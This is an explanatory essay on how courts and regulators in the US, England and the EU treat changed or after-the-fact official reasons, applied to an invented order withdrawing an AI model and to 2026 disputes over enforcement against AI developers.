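# Shifting official rationales and the credibility of AI safety enforcement

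## What a shifting rationale is, and who enforces AI safety

A shifting rationale is a change in the reason an official body gives for a decision it has already made. Agencies and company boards often change their explanations between making a decision and having it challenged. Sometimes officials have only had time to explain more fully. Sometimes the first reason turned out to be wrong, or nobody in the agency ever believed it. In AI safety, the problem arises with enforcement actions, which are decisions that restrict, penalize or exclude a particular company, product or model. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised this problem in 2026. One was over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and the other was over export controls on the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

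An invented case is easier to analyze than either of those. On March 3 a federal agency orders a company to withdraw a language model. The agency's only stated reason is a security flaw that lets users get working code for breaking into computers by phrasing their requests in a certain way. In April, researchers try the same trick on the models of five competitors, and it works on all of them. The agency takes no action against the competitors. In May a spokesman tells reporters that the order stands because the company has had a bad attitude and will not cooperate with the government.

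The security flaw is the stated ground, meaning the reason a decision-maker gives when it acts, together with the legal power or rule it relies on. How to classify the company's attitude depends on facts that the story so far leaves out.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose first that the agency had never mentioned attitude, and had instead published its test logs in April, showing the phrasing its testers used, how often the trick worked, and what code came out. That would be elaboration, meaning later detail that explains the original ground without replacing it. Elaboration is usually innocent, because officials who write an order in a hurry put down only a line or two, and the company itself will generally want more. A reader need only check whether the detail supports the original ground.

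A change in attitude is harder to judge. The agency's file on March 3 may already have held a letter in which the company's lawyers turned government testers away, even though the order did not mention it. Citing the letter in May would then give a new reason based on the same facts. This can happen honestly, since an official with two good reasons may write down only the stronger one. But officials may also search the file for another reason after the first has collapsed, and the timing in the example, a month after the researchers' finding, suggests that they did. If the agency uses the letter to defend the March order, it is a post hoc rationalization, meaning a reason first offered after the decision, usually in court or to the press.

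If the letter is instead dated April 20, the agency has a new ground based on new facts. Turning testers away may be a good reason to restrict the model from April 20 onward, but it cannot have been a reason on March 3, because it had not happened yet. The change is suspicious if the agency uses the April event to justify the March order, but not if it issues a new order with its own date and explanation. Companies that think an agency has wronged them also tend to stop cooperating, so a groundless order can produce the conduct that later seems to justify it.

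The agency could also change its position openly. In May it might admit that it was wrong to treat the flaw as peculiar to one model, withdraw that finding, and announce that from June it will block any model whose developer refuses government testing. The company may dislike the new policy, but it can read it, argue with it and see that it binds the five competitors too. US law makes such changes fairly easy. According to *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, an agency must give a reasoned explanation for changing course but need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. The change still hurts anyone who had planned around the old policy.

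The last possibility is that the new reason replaces a false one. Suppose internal messages from February show that officials were furious at the company's chief executive over a speech and were looking for something to use against the company. The security flaw was then a pretext, a stated ground that is not the real reason for the decision. In this case, the spokesman's remark in May is more truthful than the order of March 3. It is also the most harmful case for the agency, because the government made a false statement rather than an error about a security flaw.

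The spokesman would have said the same thing whether the agency was adding a ground already in its file, reacting to something new, or revealing the motive it had all along. To tell which, an outsider needs to know when the company refused to cooperate, who in the agency knew of the refusal, and what they wrote down before March 3. The agency's silence about the competitors is also evidence, but weak evidence, because an agency with a small staff cannot pursue every company at once.

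### Legitimate, predictable and credible

People who object to a change of reasons can have quite different complaints in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

A decision is legitimate if the decision-maker had the power to make it, used that power for a purpose the law allows, and followed the required procedure, including giving its real reason where the law requires one. Administrative law has long linked reasons to legitimacy. *Mind the accountability gap*, a book chapter on how the European Union enforces its law, identifies transparency and the duty to give reasons as principles that could help legitimize the use of public power.

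A decision is predictable if a company that knew the published rules and the facts about its own model could have seen it coming. A decision is credible if its intended audience believes the stated reason and expects the agency to act on such reasons in earnest. Unlike legitimacy and predictability, credibility depends on what the audience believes, and the audience may believe a false reason or doubt a genuine one.

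The March order can have any one of these properties without the others. If the agency has a broad statute against "unreasonable risk", honest testers and a proper procedure, but publishes no standard for what counts as a serious flaw and keeps its test logs secret, the order is legitimate, but no company could have foreseen it and few will believe the explanation. If the agency blocks a model each time a developer criticizes the agency in public, always naming some technical flaw, then by the fourth time everyone in the industry can predict the next order, but it is neither legitimate nor believed. Finally, if the flaw is a pretext that nobody has discovered, in the agency's first case of the kind, the public believes the explanation. The order is then credible for now, although it is illegitimate and nobody could have predicted it.

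These distinctions apply to complaints about US policy in 2026. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, objected in June to "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process" for releasing models, according to a Politico report relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). His complaint was about predictability and did not address the administration's justification, that powerful new models raised security concerns. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, the lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026) called the government's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. The first charge concerns predictability and the second legitimacy, and either could be true while the other is false. Noble and McSherry write for the Electronic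 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so theirs is an advocate's reading.

### Who can restrict a model, and to whom they owe reasons

Several bodies that already had other responsibilities now each enforce part of AI safety, and their duties to explain their decisions vary widely.

Consumer and privacy regulators act against companies that mislead people or mishandle their data. The main one in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). When an agency like the FTC holds a formal hearing, the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, entitles the company to timely notice of the legal authority for the hearing and of "the matters of fact and law asserted", so the company knows the grounds before it has to respond. Companies can challenge the FTC's orders in a federal court of appeals. In Europe, national data protection authorities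 enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Recital 129 in the European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016) says that a binding measure should be in writing, be dated and signed, give its reasons and mention the right to a remedy. A recital guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding by itself, but this one comes close to listing what a regulator should do to put a lasting reason on record.

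Vehicle regulators oversee AI that drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls across the United States, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues and suspends permits for driverless cars. Another section of the U.S. Code requires a federal agency that denies a written request, such as one for an exemption from a safety standard, to notify the applicant promptly. The notice must include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. The agency owes this notice to the applicant, and the duty does not by itself entitle the public to anything.

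Export-control officials, chiefly in the Commerce Department, decide what technology may leave the country and who abroad may use it. They have the most discretion of all the enforcers. With two listed exceptions, the relevant section of the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* provisions exempts their work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. The exemption removes both the Act's duty to state grounds for a denial and the ordinary route to court. A company could still raise a constitutional claim or make the narrow argument that the agency had acted wholly outside its powers.

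Defense agencies decide which suppliers the military buys from and can exclude a company. The hearing rules in Section 554 of the Administrative Procedure Act do not apply to "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions", so the company may get no advance notice of the case against it. The Act as a whole, however, exempts only certain military bodies, such as courts-martial and military authority in the field in time of war. A decision made in the Pentagon can therefore still come before a judge, though judges often defer to the agency's judgment.

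The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities handle most other AI systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

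The Office must give the company its reasons in a set order. Before a fine, *Article 101* of the AI Act obliges the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and access to the documents that the findings mention. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, on a prima facie finding that the company broke the rules. It can also reopen a closed case, such as when the company gave misleading information or the risks from the model have changed significantly. The Commission therefore has a separate procedure for raising a new ground based on new facts, and it begins with a new decision. The EU's founding treaty, in its *Part Six Institutional and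 Financial Provisions*, also requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The EU AI Office's credibility depends partly on its staff, because careful reasons for its decisions do little if companies doubt that anyone has time to enforce them. A report by the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

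Courts mostly review agency action after the fact. A US court judges an agency on the grounds the agency itself invoked, using tests set out in the next section. The Congressional Research Service notes that the President does not count as an agency under the Act, that some courts have declined to review press releases, and that a decision not to enforce is presumptively unreviewable. In the invented case, a judge could examine the March 3 order, but the spokesman's remark probably could not be challenged by itself. The lack of action against the competitors would need no explanation, except so far as it made the order against the one company look inconsistent.

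Company safety boards are bodies inside or attached to a company that can decide or review safety matters, such as whether to release a model. Administrative law does not apply to them. They must give their reasons to whomever the company's charter or policy names, usually the directors. The public learns only what the company chooses to publish, unless a statute or the company's own promise requires more.

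### The administrative record and the date on a document

The administrative record is the set of documents an agency had before it when it made a decision, and a US court normally reviews the decision using only those documents. For the March 3 order, the record would contain the test results, the testers' memo, any letters from the company, and the order itself. *Administrative Records After Department of Commerce v. New York* (Gavoor and Platt, 2020) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to review "the whole record" but does not define the phrase. *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a 2019 case about a question the government wanted to add to the census, was the first in decades in which the Supreme Court considered what belongs in the record.

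Dates matter because they show which reasons existed before anyone challenged the decision. If a memo written on March 2, before the agency acted, complains that the company turns testers away, it is evidence that an official had the refusal in mind at the time of the decision. An identical memo written on May 10, after the challenge, shows only that the complaint had become useful for defending the decision.

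Courts hold to this even when the late explanation is a good one. In *Consumer Federation of America v. U.S. Dept. of Health & Human Services*, a health department official gave the trial court a declaration explaining the department's rules for testing the proficiency of people who examine cell samples in laboratories. The appeals court thought the explanation "might have passed muster if timely proffered", but declined to consider it because it was not in the record, and sent that part of the rules back. In *AT&T Information Systems, Inc. v. General Services Administration* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dealt with a similar declaration by an official of the government's purchasing agency. The judges held that officials may sometimes elaborate on a reason already in the record, but may not use that exception to supply a reason where the record has none,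 which would be post hoc rationalization.

The record's main weakness is that the agency assembles it. Officials who know that a judge may read the file will write with the judge in mind, and they rarely admit to a pretext in writing. Courts let a challenger look beyond the record only on a strong showing of bad faith. A tidy record is therefore weak evidence of an honest motive, but a record that contains nothing about the stated ground is strong evidence against one.

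In Europe the nearest equivalent is the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and experts acting for the company can normally see the documents in it without redactions, but they have no right to see the Commission's internal documents. The company can therefore check whether the evidence supports the findings, but has much less chance of learning whether officials had another motive. Export control offers even less access, because Congress exempted it from the sections of the Act that contain the "whole record" rule. Outsiders who want to know the original reason for an export control decision, or for a company board's decision, depend largely on what the decision-maker published at the time.

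## What courts require of an official explanation

In 1943, in a dispute over shares in a utility company, the US Supreme Court ruled that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency itself gave. A judge can therefore strike down a decision that a better reason would have supported. Most of the later law on changed explanations builds on this rule.

### The Chenery cases

The Federal Water Service Corporation, which controlled water, gas and electricity companies, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. Between 1937 and 1940, while the SEC considered one plan after another, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. Under the fourth plan, the managers' holdings would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers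 convert the preferred shares they had bought, as other holders could, and made them surrender those shares at cost plus 4 percent interest. It reasoned that managers hold a position of trust and that courts had long forbidden people in such positions to trade like this.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that none of the precedents the SEC had cited stopped managers from buying shares merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers argued instead that managers control the timing of a reorganization and that the agency's long experience showed the need for a strict rule. The justices accepted that this argument might have justified the SEC's order, but they sent the case back because the order did not rest on it.

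Appeal judges normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for a wrong reason, because they can supply the correct reason themselves. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained why they cannot do the same for an agency by comparing it to a jury. When a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and the jury has not found it, the appeal judges cannot find it instead. Congress had likewise given the SEC, not the judges, the job of deciding what was fair to investors, so a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making the SEC's decision for it. The rule does not apply to Congress itself. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds other than those Congress stated.

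The SEC reached the same result on its second attempt. In 1945 it wrote that managers who buy shares during a reorganization have the temptation and the means to keep the price low, whether or not they do so, and that treating their shares equally was therefore unfair under the statute. The managers protested that they had already won. The Supreme Court upheld the SEC in 1947, while noting that it had "recast its rationale". The first ruling had rejected only the SEC's reasons, so the agency was free to take up the question again. The Court added that an agency must state its ground clearly enough that judges need not guess at it. It also allowed the agency to announce a new standard in a single case and apply it to past conduct, if not doing so would cause more harm than applying it retroactively. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the majority was relying on the SEC's experience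 "in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted", a passage that The Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003) quotes.

### The record and the reasoned explanation

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this test, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court sets aside a decision that lacks a reasoned explanation. The Act does not specify what the explanation must contain or where a judge should look for it.

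In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Secretary of Transportation John Volpe had approved a six-lane road through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed highway money for a road through a public park only where there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and Volpe did not explain why he thought none existed. After local residents sued, the government produced affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court called them post hoc rationalizations and told the trial judge to examine the full record that Volpe had before him. Because Volpe had left no findings, the judge could also call officials to testify about their reasons. When officials do write findings at the time, judges question them only on the strong showing of bad faith mentioned earlier. Officials therefore have a personal incentive to write their reasons down promptly, since doing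 so usually spares them from testifying.

In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused to license a new one in Hartsville, South Carolina. He explained in a short letter that he was not persuaded the town needed it. An appeals court ordered a fresh trial of the whole question. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the letter, though curt, gave the reason for his decision, and that judges should test that reason against the existing record. If they needed more, they could ask the Comptroller to explain that reason further. Challengers have to stay within the record too. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavored e-cigarettes, the justices refused to consider a study of teenage vaping that appeared after the companies had applied for approval.

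*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the quality of an agency's reasoning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and in 1981 it dropped the whole requirement. Its main reason was that carmakers planned to install automatic belts that owners could detach, which might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that doubts about detachable belts did not justify dropping the airbag option. An agency must examine the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a standard the Court repeated in 2025. Judges are not supposed to substitute their own judgment for the agency's, so a debatable choice can survive if the explanation covers all of it.

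### Announced changes of policy

For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) permitted fleeting, non-literal uses of swear words on television, but it then decided that even a single use could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the broadcasters' argument that an agency reversing itself needs an especially strong justification. The ruling set the lenient standard described in the first section, under which an agency need only give good reasons for its new policy and show that it knows it is changing position. The Court asked for a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

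The e-cigarette case shows how much room this leaves. Makers of flavored vaping liquids had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their products were "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In meetings and guidance documents, officials described the evidence they might accept and said they would not require any specific studies. The FDA then issued a first wave of denials to 320 applicants seeking approval for about 1.2 million products. The makers who went to court had supplied no randomized trial, long-term study or comparably strong evidence that their dessert, candy and fruit flavors had benefits over tobacco flavor. They argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied, and a federal appeals court agreed.

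The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito accepted that companies might have expected a less demanding standard, but found it "hard to find in all this verbiage any specific commitments" about evidence. Without such commitments, the FDA had no earlier position to change. An agency is therefore safer in court if it writes vague guidance than if it writes clear guidance and later changes it, which is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to be predictable.

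The Court also gave little weight to the makers' reliance. Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, and he contrasted it with an earlier case in which an industry had relied on a policy for decades. The Court left open whether the rules on changing position apply to nonbinding guidance. The parties had not disputed the point, and *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) lists it as unsettled.

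### Reasons that may not be the real ones

In the cases so far, the judges assumed that officials believed what they had written. Challengers disputed this in two cases that the Supreme Court decided a year apart, with opposite results.

In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry to the United States from eight countries, saying that a worldwide review had found shortcomings in the information their governments shared about travelers, or other security risks. Opponents argued that security was a pretext for religious discrimination, since as a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four. The majority was willing to consider the President's statements, but would uphold the policy as long as it could reasonably be understood to rest on something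 other than religious hostility, and it found that the review by several agencies met that test. The Court gave the government close to full deference, meaning that it readily accepted the government's judgment. This was a constitutional case about the President's power over the borders, and the ordinary tests for agencies did not apply.

A year later the Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal papers to the record. They showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his own staff "went to great lengths to elicit the request", according to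 the opinion reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) summarizes the unusual ruling that the rationale was reasonable and reasonably explained, but unlawful because Ross's department had contrived it.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both opinions, ruled against the census question because the only stated reason for it seemed to be false. Agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Totenberg and Wang in *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. He did not say that officials must disclose every motive. An official may take office wanting a policy and then look for legal support for it, and most decisions have unstated reasons as well as stated ones.

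Four justices disagreed on this point. Justice Clarence Thomas observed that the Court had never before struck down agency action as pretextual, according to *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019), a criticism of the ruling by the Independent Women's Forum, an advocacy group. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reported that Alito thought judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons". The decision left Ross free to try again with a better explanation, but the printing deadline was close. On July 2, five days after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that the form would not include the question, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). President Trump then looked for a way to restore it and gave up on July 11.

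### A new reason or a new decision

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court explained how an agency that loses for lack of a good explanation can supply a better one. The case concerned DACA, a program that let some 700,000 people who had arrived in the country as children without authorization stay for renewable two-year periods and work legally. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the program on the sole ground that it was unlawful. Several trial judges found her explanation inadequate, and one gave the department 90 days to write a fuller one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded in June 2018 with a memo that left Duke's decision in place and defended it. Nielsen repeated that the program was illegal, but added that its legality was at least doubtful and that there were policy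 reasons to end it, such as leaving the matter to Congress.

Roberts wrote that an agency in this position has two options. It can explain more fully what it was thinking when it acted, without adding new reasons, or it can make a new decision for any lawful reason, following whatever procedure a new decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so the Court considered only Duke's original ground. Even "doubtful legality" counted as a new reason, because an agency that thinks a program is illegal presumably has to act, while one that is merely unsure may leave the program alone.

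Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons applied to lawyers' arguments, not to a memo from a cabinet secretary. He thought it would be a useless formality to make Nielsen issue a new decision before anyone could consider her reasons. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and that late reasons force everyone else to chase a moving target. The majority then found Duke's ground insufficient. The Attorney General's legal objections had mainly concerned the program's benefits, such as work permits. Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without those benefits, which was the same mistake as dropping airbags because of doubts about seatbelts. She had also not weighed how far people had relied on the program. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What the DACA Rescission Case Means for Administrative Law* stresses that all sides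 agreed the department could still end DACA if it did so properly.

The department took the second course in its next big dispute. A 2019 program made certain migrants wait in Mexico while US immigration courts considered their cases. In June 2021, under President Biden, the department ended the program. Texas and Missouri sued, and a trial judge found the decision arbitrary and ordered the department to keep the program running. While the appeal was pending, the department ended the program again in a memo of October 29 that gave new reasons, according to *Biden v. Texas* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that took part in the case. The appeals court held that the October memo had no legal effect. The Supreme Court reversed. Willamette Law Online's *Biden v. Texas* (2022) reports that the Court relied on *Regents* in finding that the Secretary's new reasons were not post hoc rationalizations,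 because he had given them in a new decision. The lower court then had to judge the October memo, rather than the June one, under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Both secretaries wrote a longer memo to defend a result that a judge had rejected. Nielsen left the old decision standing, while the October memo replaced it. The difference matters legally because a replacement has its own date and record and can be challenged separately.

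### After a court finds a mistake

A judge who finds a flaw in an agency's explanation still has to decide whether it matters. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", also called the harmless-error rule. If one of an agency's many factual findings is wrong, but the error clearly affected neither the procedure nor the result, sending the case back would be pointless. The same may be true if the law required the agency to take that action anyway.

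Courts have more difficulty when the agency had a choice and insists that it would have decided the same way. The FDA had told e-cigarette makers that their plans for keeping products away from young people would be "critical", and then, "for the sake of efficiency", did not evaluate them. In the Supreme Court it no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications too. The appeals court had held that only a legal duty to reach the same result could excuse a mistake, and the justices thought this too strict. But they also doubted the FDA's position, because if judges could uphold any decision that the agency would have made anyway, harmless error "might swallow the remand rule", the rule from *Chenery* that a decision resting on a bad reason normally goes back to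 the agency. The justices left the question to the appeals court. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation called this the Court's first extended discussion of the harmless-error rule, 79 years after Congress enacted it.

If the mistake was not harmless, the court remands the decision, or sends it back to the agency. Usually it also vacates the decision, which cancels it. But a court can remand without vacatur, leaving the decision in force while the agency tries to give better reasons. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which a uranium processor challenged the annual fees the commission charged it. The D.C. Circuit found the explanation for the fees inadequate but left them in place. It weighed how serious the defect was, and so how likely the agency was to be able to justify its choice, against the disruption of cancelling a decision that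 might soon return. If the court had cancelled the fees, the agency would have had to refund money that it probably could not have recovered later, even under a properly explained rule. A judge can also vacate a decision but delay the effect, as the trial judge in the DACA case did for 90 days.

The remedy can matter more to a developer than the ruling, because a developer that wins its case against an agency's ban could still be unable to release its model for months while officials write a better explanation.

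### Decisions that judges do not review

Several of the enforcers in AI safety can act, or decline to act, without facing any of these tests. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, and the FDA refused. The Supreme Court declined to review the refusal, establishing the presumption against review mentioned in the first section. The Court later explained in *Regents* that a refusal to enforce involves balancing factors within the agency's expertise, resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, and gives judges no action to examine. The presumption did not protect the decision to end DACA, because DACA went beyond inaction and set up a process for granting people benefits.

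National security law puts other decisions wholly or mostly beyond judges' review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a dismissed CIA employee could not argue that his dismissal was arbitrary, because the statute let the director dismiss anyone when he thought it advisable. The employee could still bring constitutional claims. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's judgment that the purchase was a threat, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. That right did not let a judge decide whether the President's reason was sound. Export controls also fall mostly outside the Administrative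 Procedure Act, as the first section explained.

### Late reasons in England and the European Union

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, though statutes often do and judges require reasons in some cases where fairness demands it. The main case on late reasons is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A family had left a home in Greece, saying that relatives had harassed them there, and applied to the council as homeless. The council's letter refused them because they could reasonably have stayed in Greece. After they sued, a council officer said in evidence that he had not believed they were harassed. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on this. Officials may clarify their reasons in court but may not give quite different ones. In exceptional cases they may also correct or add to their reasons, for instance where a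 typing error or a badly worded sentence has obscured what they meant.

English judges have some flexibility to accept reasons given after a decision. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the judge considered whether the later reasons were consistent with the earlier ones, whether they were the real reasons at the time, and how long they took to be given. Since 2015, English courts must also normally refuse a remedy when it is highly likely that the result would have been much the same without the error. This is a firmer harmless-error rule than the one US courts are still debating.

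The EU's founding treaty requires its institutions to state reasons for their decisions. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle give its reasons to the person affected at the same time as the decision, and that disclosing them during the court case does not repair the omission. The Commission may still explain in court a reason that the decision already contains. When judges decide the size of a fine, they can also substitute their own assessment for the Commission's. In *KNP BT v Commission* (2000), a case about a cartel of cardboard makers, the Court of Justice accepted that they could then consider information the decision had left out.

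Officials must still give reasons when they act on security grounds. *Commission v Kadi* (2013) concerned a Saudi businessman whom the EU had placed on a terrorism sanctions list. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one stated reason is sufficiently detailed and supported by evidence, and it found that none of the reasons for listing Kadi met that standard. This review was much stricter than in *Trump v. Hawaii*, though the two cases arose under different powers.

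### The invented order under each rule

The hypothetical agency in the first section ordered a model off the market on March 3 because of a security flaw. Researchers found the same flaw in five competitors' models in April, and in May an agency spokesman said the order was because of the company's attitude. Suppose a US court can review the order under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The April finding would do the most to make the public doubt the order, but it would matter much less in court because it came after March 3 and so is not in the record. If the order said or assumed that the flaw was unique to one model, the company can argue that officials lacked evidence for that claim at the time, and under *State Farm* it can ask why they never checked the competitors. If the order said only that the flaw was dangerous, it may well survive. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, the agency's failure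 to act against the five others is not a separate ground for a lawsuit.

Any court would accept test logs from February as support for the stated flaw. If the letter in which the company's lawyers turned testers away was in the file on March 3 but not mentioned in the order, a US judge could read it but could not uphold the order on the basis of it. An EU court or an English judge would probably take the same view, though the English judge might consider evidence from an official who could prove, from notes made at the time, that the refusal was one of the original reasons and that the order left it out by mistake. If the letter dates from April 20, no court would accept it as a reason for what the agency did in March.

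In the United States, the agency can easily correct the problem in both situations. It can withdraw the March order and issue a new one that cites the letter, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its October memo. If it wants a general rule from June against models whose developers refuse testing, *Fox* requires it to acknowledge the change and give good reasons. Because it is also withdrawing its factual finding that the flaw was peculiar to one model, it should explain what it got wrong. The company's reliance on three months of the old policy would carry little weight. The company may do better if the court has to choose a remedy for the March order, since a judge who doubts that the agency can justify the order has less reason to leave it in force.

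Legal systems differ more in how they treat pretext. In a US court, the company could invoke the census case using the February messages, in which officials look for something to use against the chief executive. But it would first have to obtain the messages, and it would have to show that the flaw was not a real concern at all. If officials were angry about the speech and also worried about the flaw, the census ruling may not help, although the company could argue separately that the government had punished the executive for speaking. If the President had issued the order on security grounds, the court might ask only whether the security explanation was plausible. English judges can quash a decision made for an improper purpose, and EU courts can annul one for misuse of powers, but both need evidence of the motive.

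A judge can reject the lawyers' letter because it came too late without finding that officials invented the reason. They may have had it in mind all along, as Nielsen's department may have had its policy reasons. If the test logs support the agency's claim of a flaw and the February messages never come to light, a judge could also uphold the March order without finding that officials were sincere. The agency would then have a lawful order, but the competitors who heard the spokesman in May would still have no reason to believe that it acted because of the flaw.

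## Arguments for and against holding officials to their first reasons

Under the *Chenery* rule, a judge sometimes sets aside an order that the agency could have justified with a better reason. In the invented case, a dangerous model might return to the market because officials wrote down a weak reason in March and didn't think of a strong one until May. Defenders of the rule have to justify that outcome.

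### Who decided, and who has to comply

The usual defense of holding agencies to their first reasons is that government lawyers will say anything to win. Kevin Stack, a law professor, argues in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the rule also has a basis in the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make law. Congress may let agencies make binding decisions only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", a standard for the agency to follow. According to Stack, courts used to ask also whether the statute required the agency to state its grounds whenever it used the power. Courts no longer ask this as a constitutional question, but he thinks judges still enforce the same requirement when they refuse to consider a reason offered late. Congress can pass a statute without explaining it, but on this view it cannot give an agency the same freedom.

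Holding officials to their first reasons gives the public some assurance that the officials who answer for a decision chose the reasons for it. In the invented case, the head of the agency signed an order about a security flaw. In May, a spokesman brings up the company's attitude, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether its head considered that reason or would take responsibility for it. Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* also suggests that the rule should cover the President's own use of statutory powers, which would matter for any AI restriction that came directly from the White House.

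Lawyers debated the rule in 1998 at a convention of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Ronald Levin, an expert on judicial review, said that an agency with a policy in place has an incentive to offer any rationale that will keep that policy, according to the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999). Judge Silberman of the D.C. Circuit also worried that a judge might ask the agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to argue some point. The lawyer, wanting to win, would say yes, and the judge's idea would become the agency's position.

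Holding officials to their first reason also benefits the company, which can respond only to the reason it has been given. A developer that learns of a flaw in its model will spend time and money fixing it or showing that it is minor, and much of that effort is wasted if the agency can then switch to another reason.

In *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, Lawson and Postell make a wider complaint about fair notice. They criticize the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in the same dispute, which let agencies announce new standards while deciding individual cases. They think this raises serious due process concerns, at least when an agency takes away someone's life, liberty or property. The decision also had thin support, according to *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine*. Four justices signed the opinion, one agreed only with the result, two dissented and two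 took no part. In *Chenery II Revisited*, Deacon argues for keeping the core of the decision.

This dispute matters for AI because an agency that gives a new reason for an enforcement action may also be applying a new standard. If no published rule required developers to admit government testers, an order punishing a refusal would surprise the company even if the agency had given that reason on the first day, so holding officials to their first reasons cannot make up for a missing rule.

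### Promises that companies can believe

Economists have an argument for strictness that applies even if every official is honest. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it will never build dams there, but everyone knows it will prefer to protect the houses once they exist, so people build anyway. If the government had been unable to reverse its decision, the flood plain would have stayed empty.

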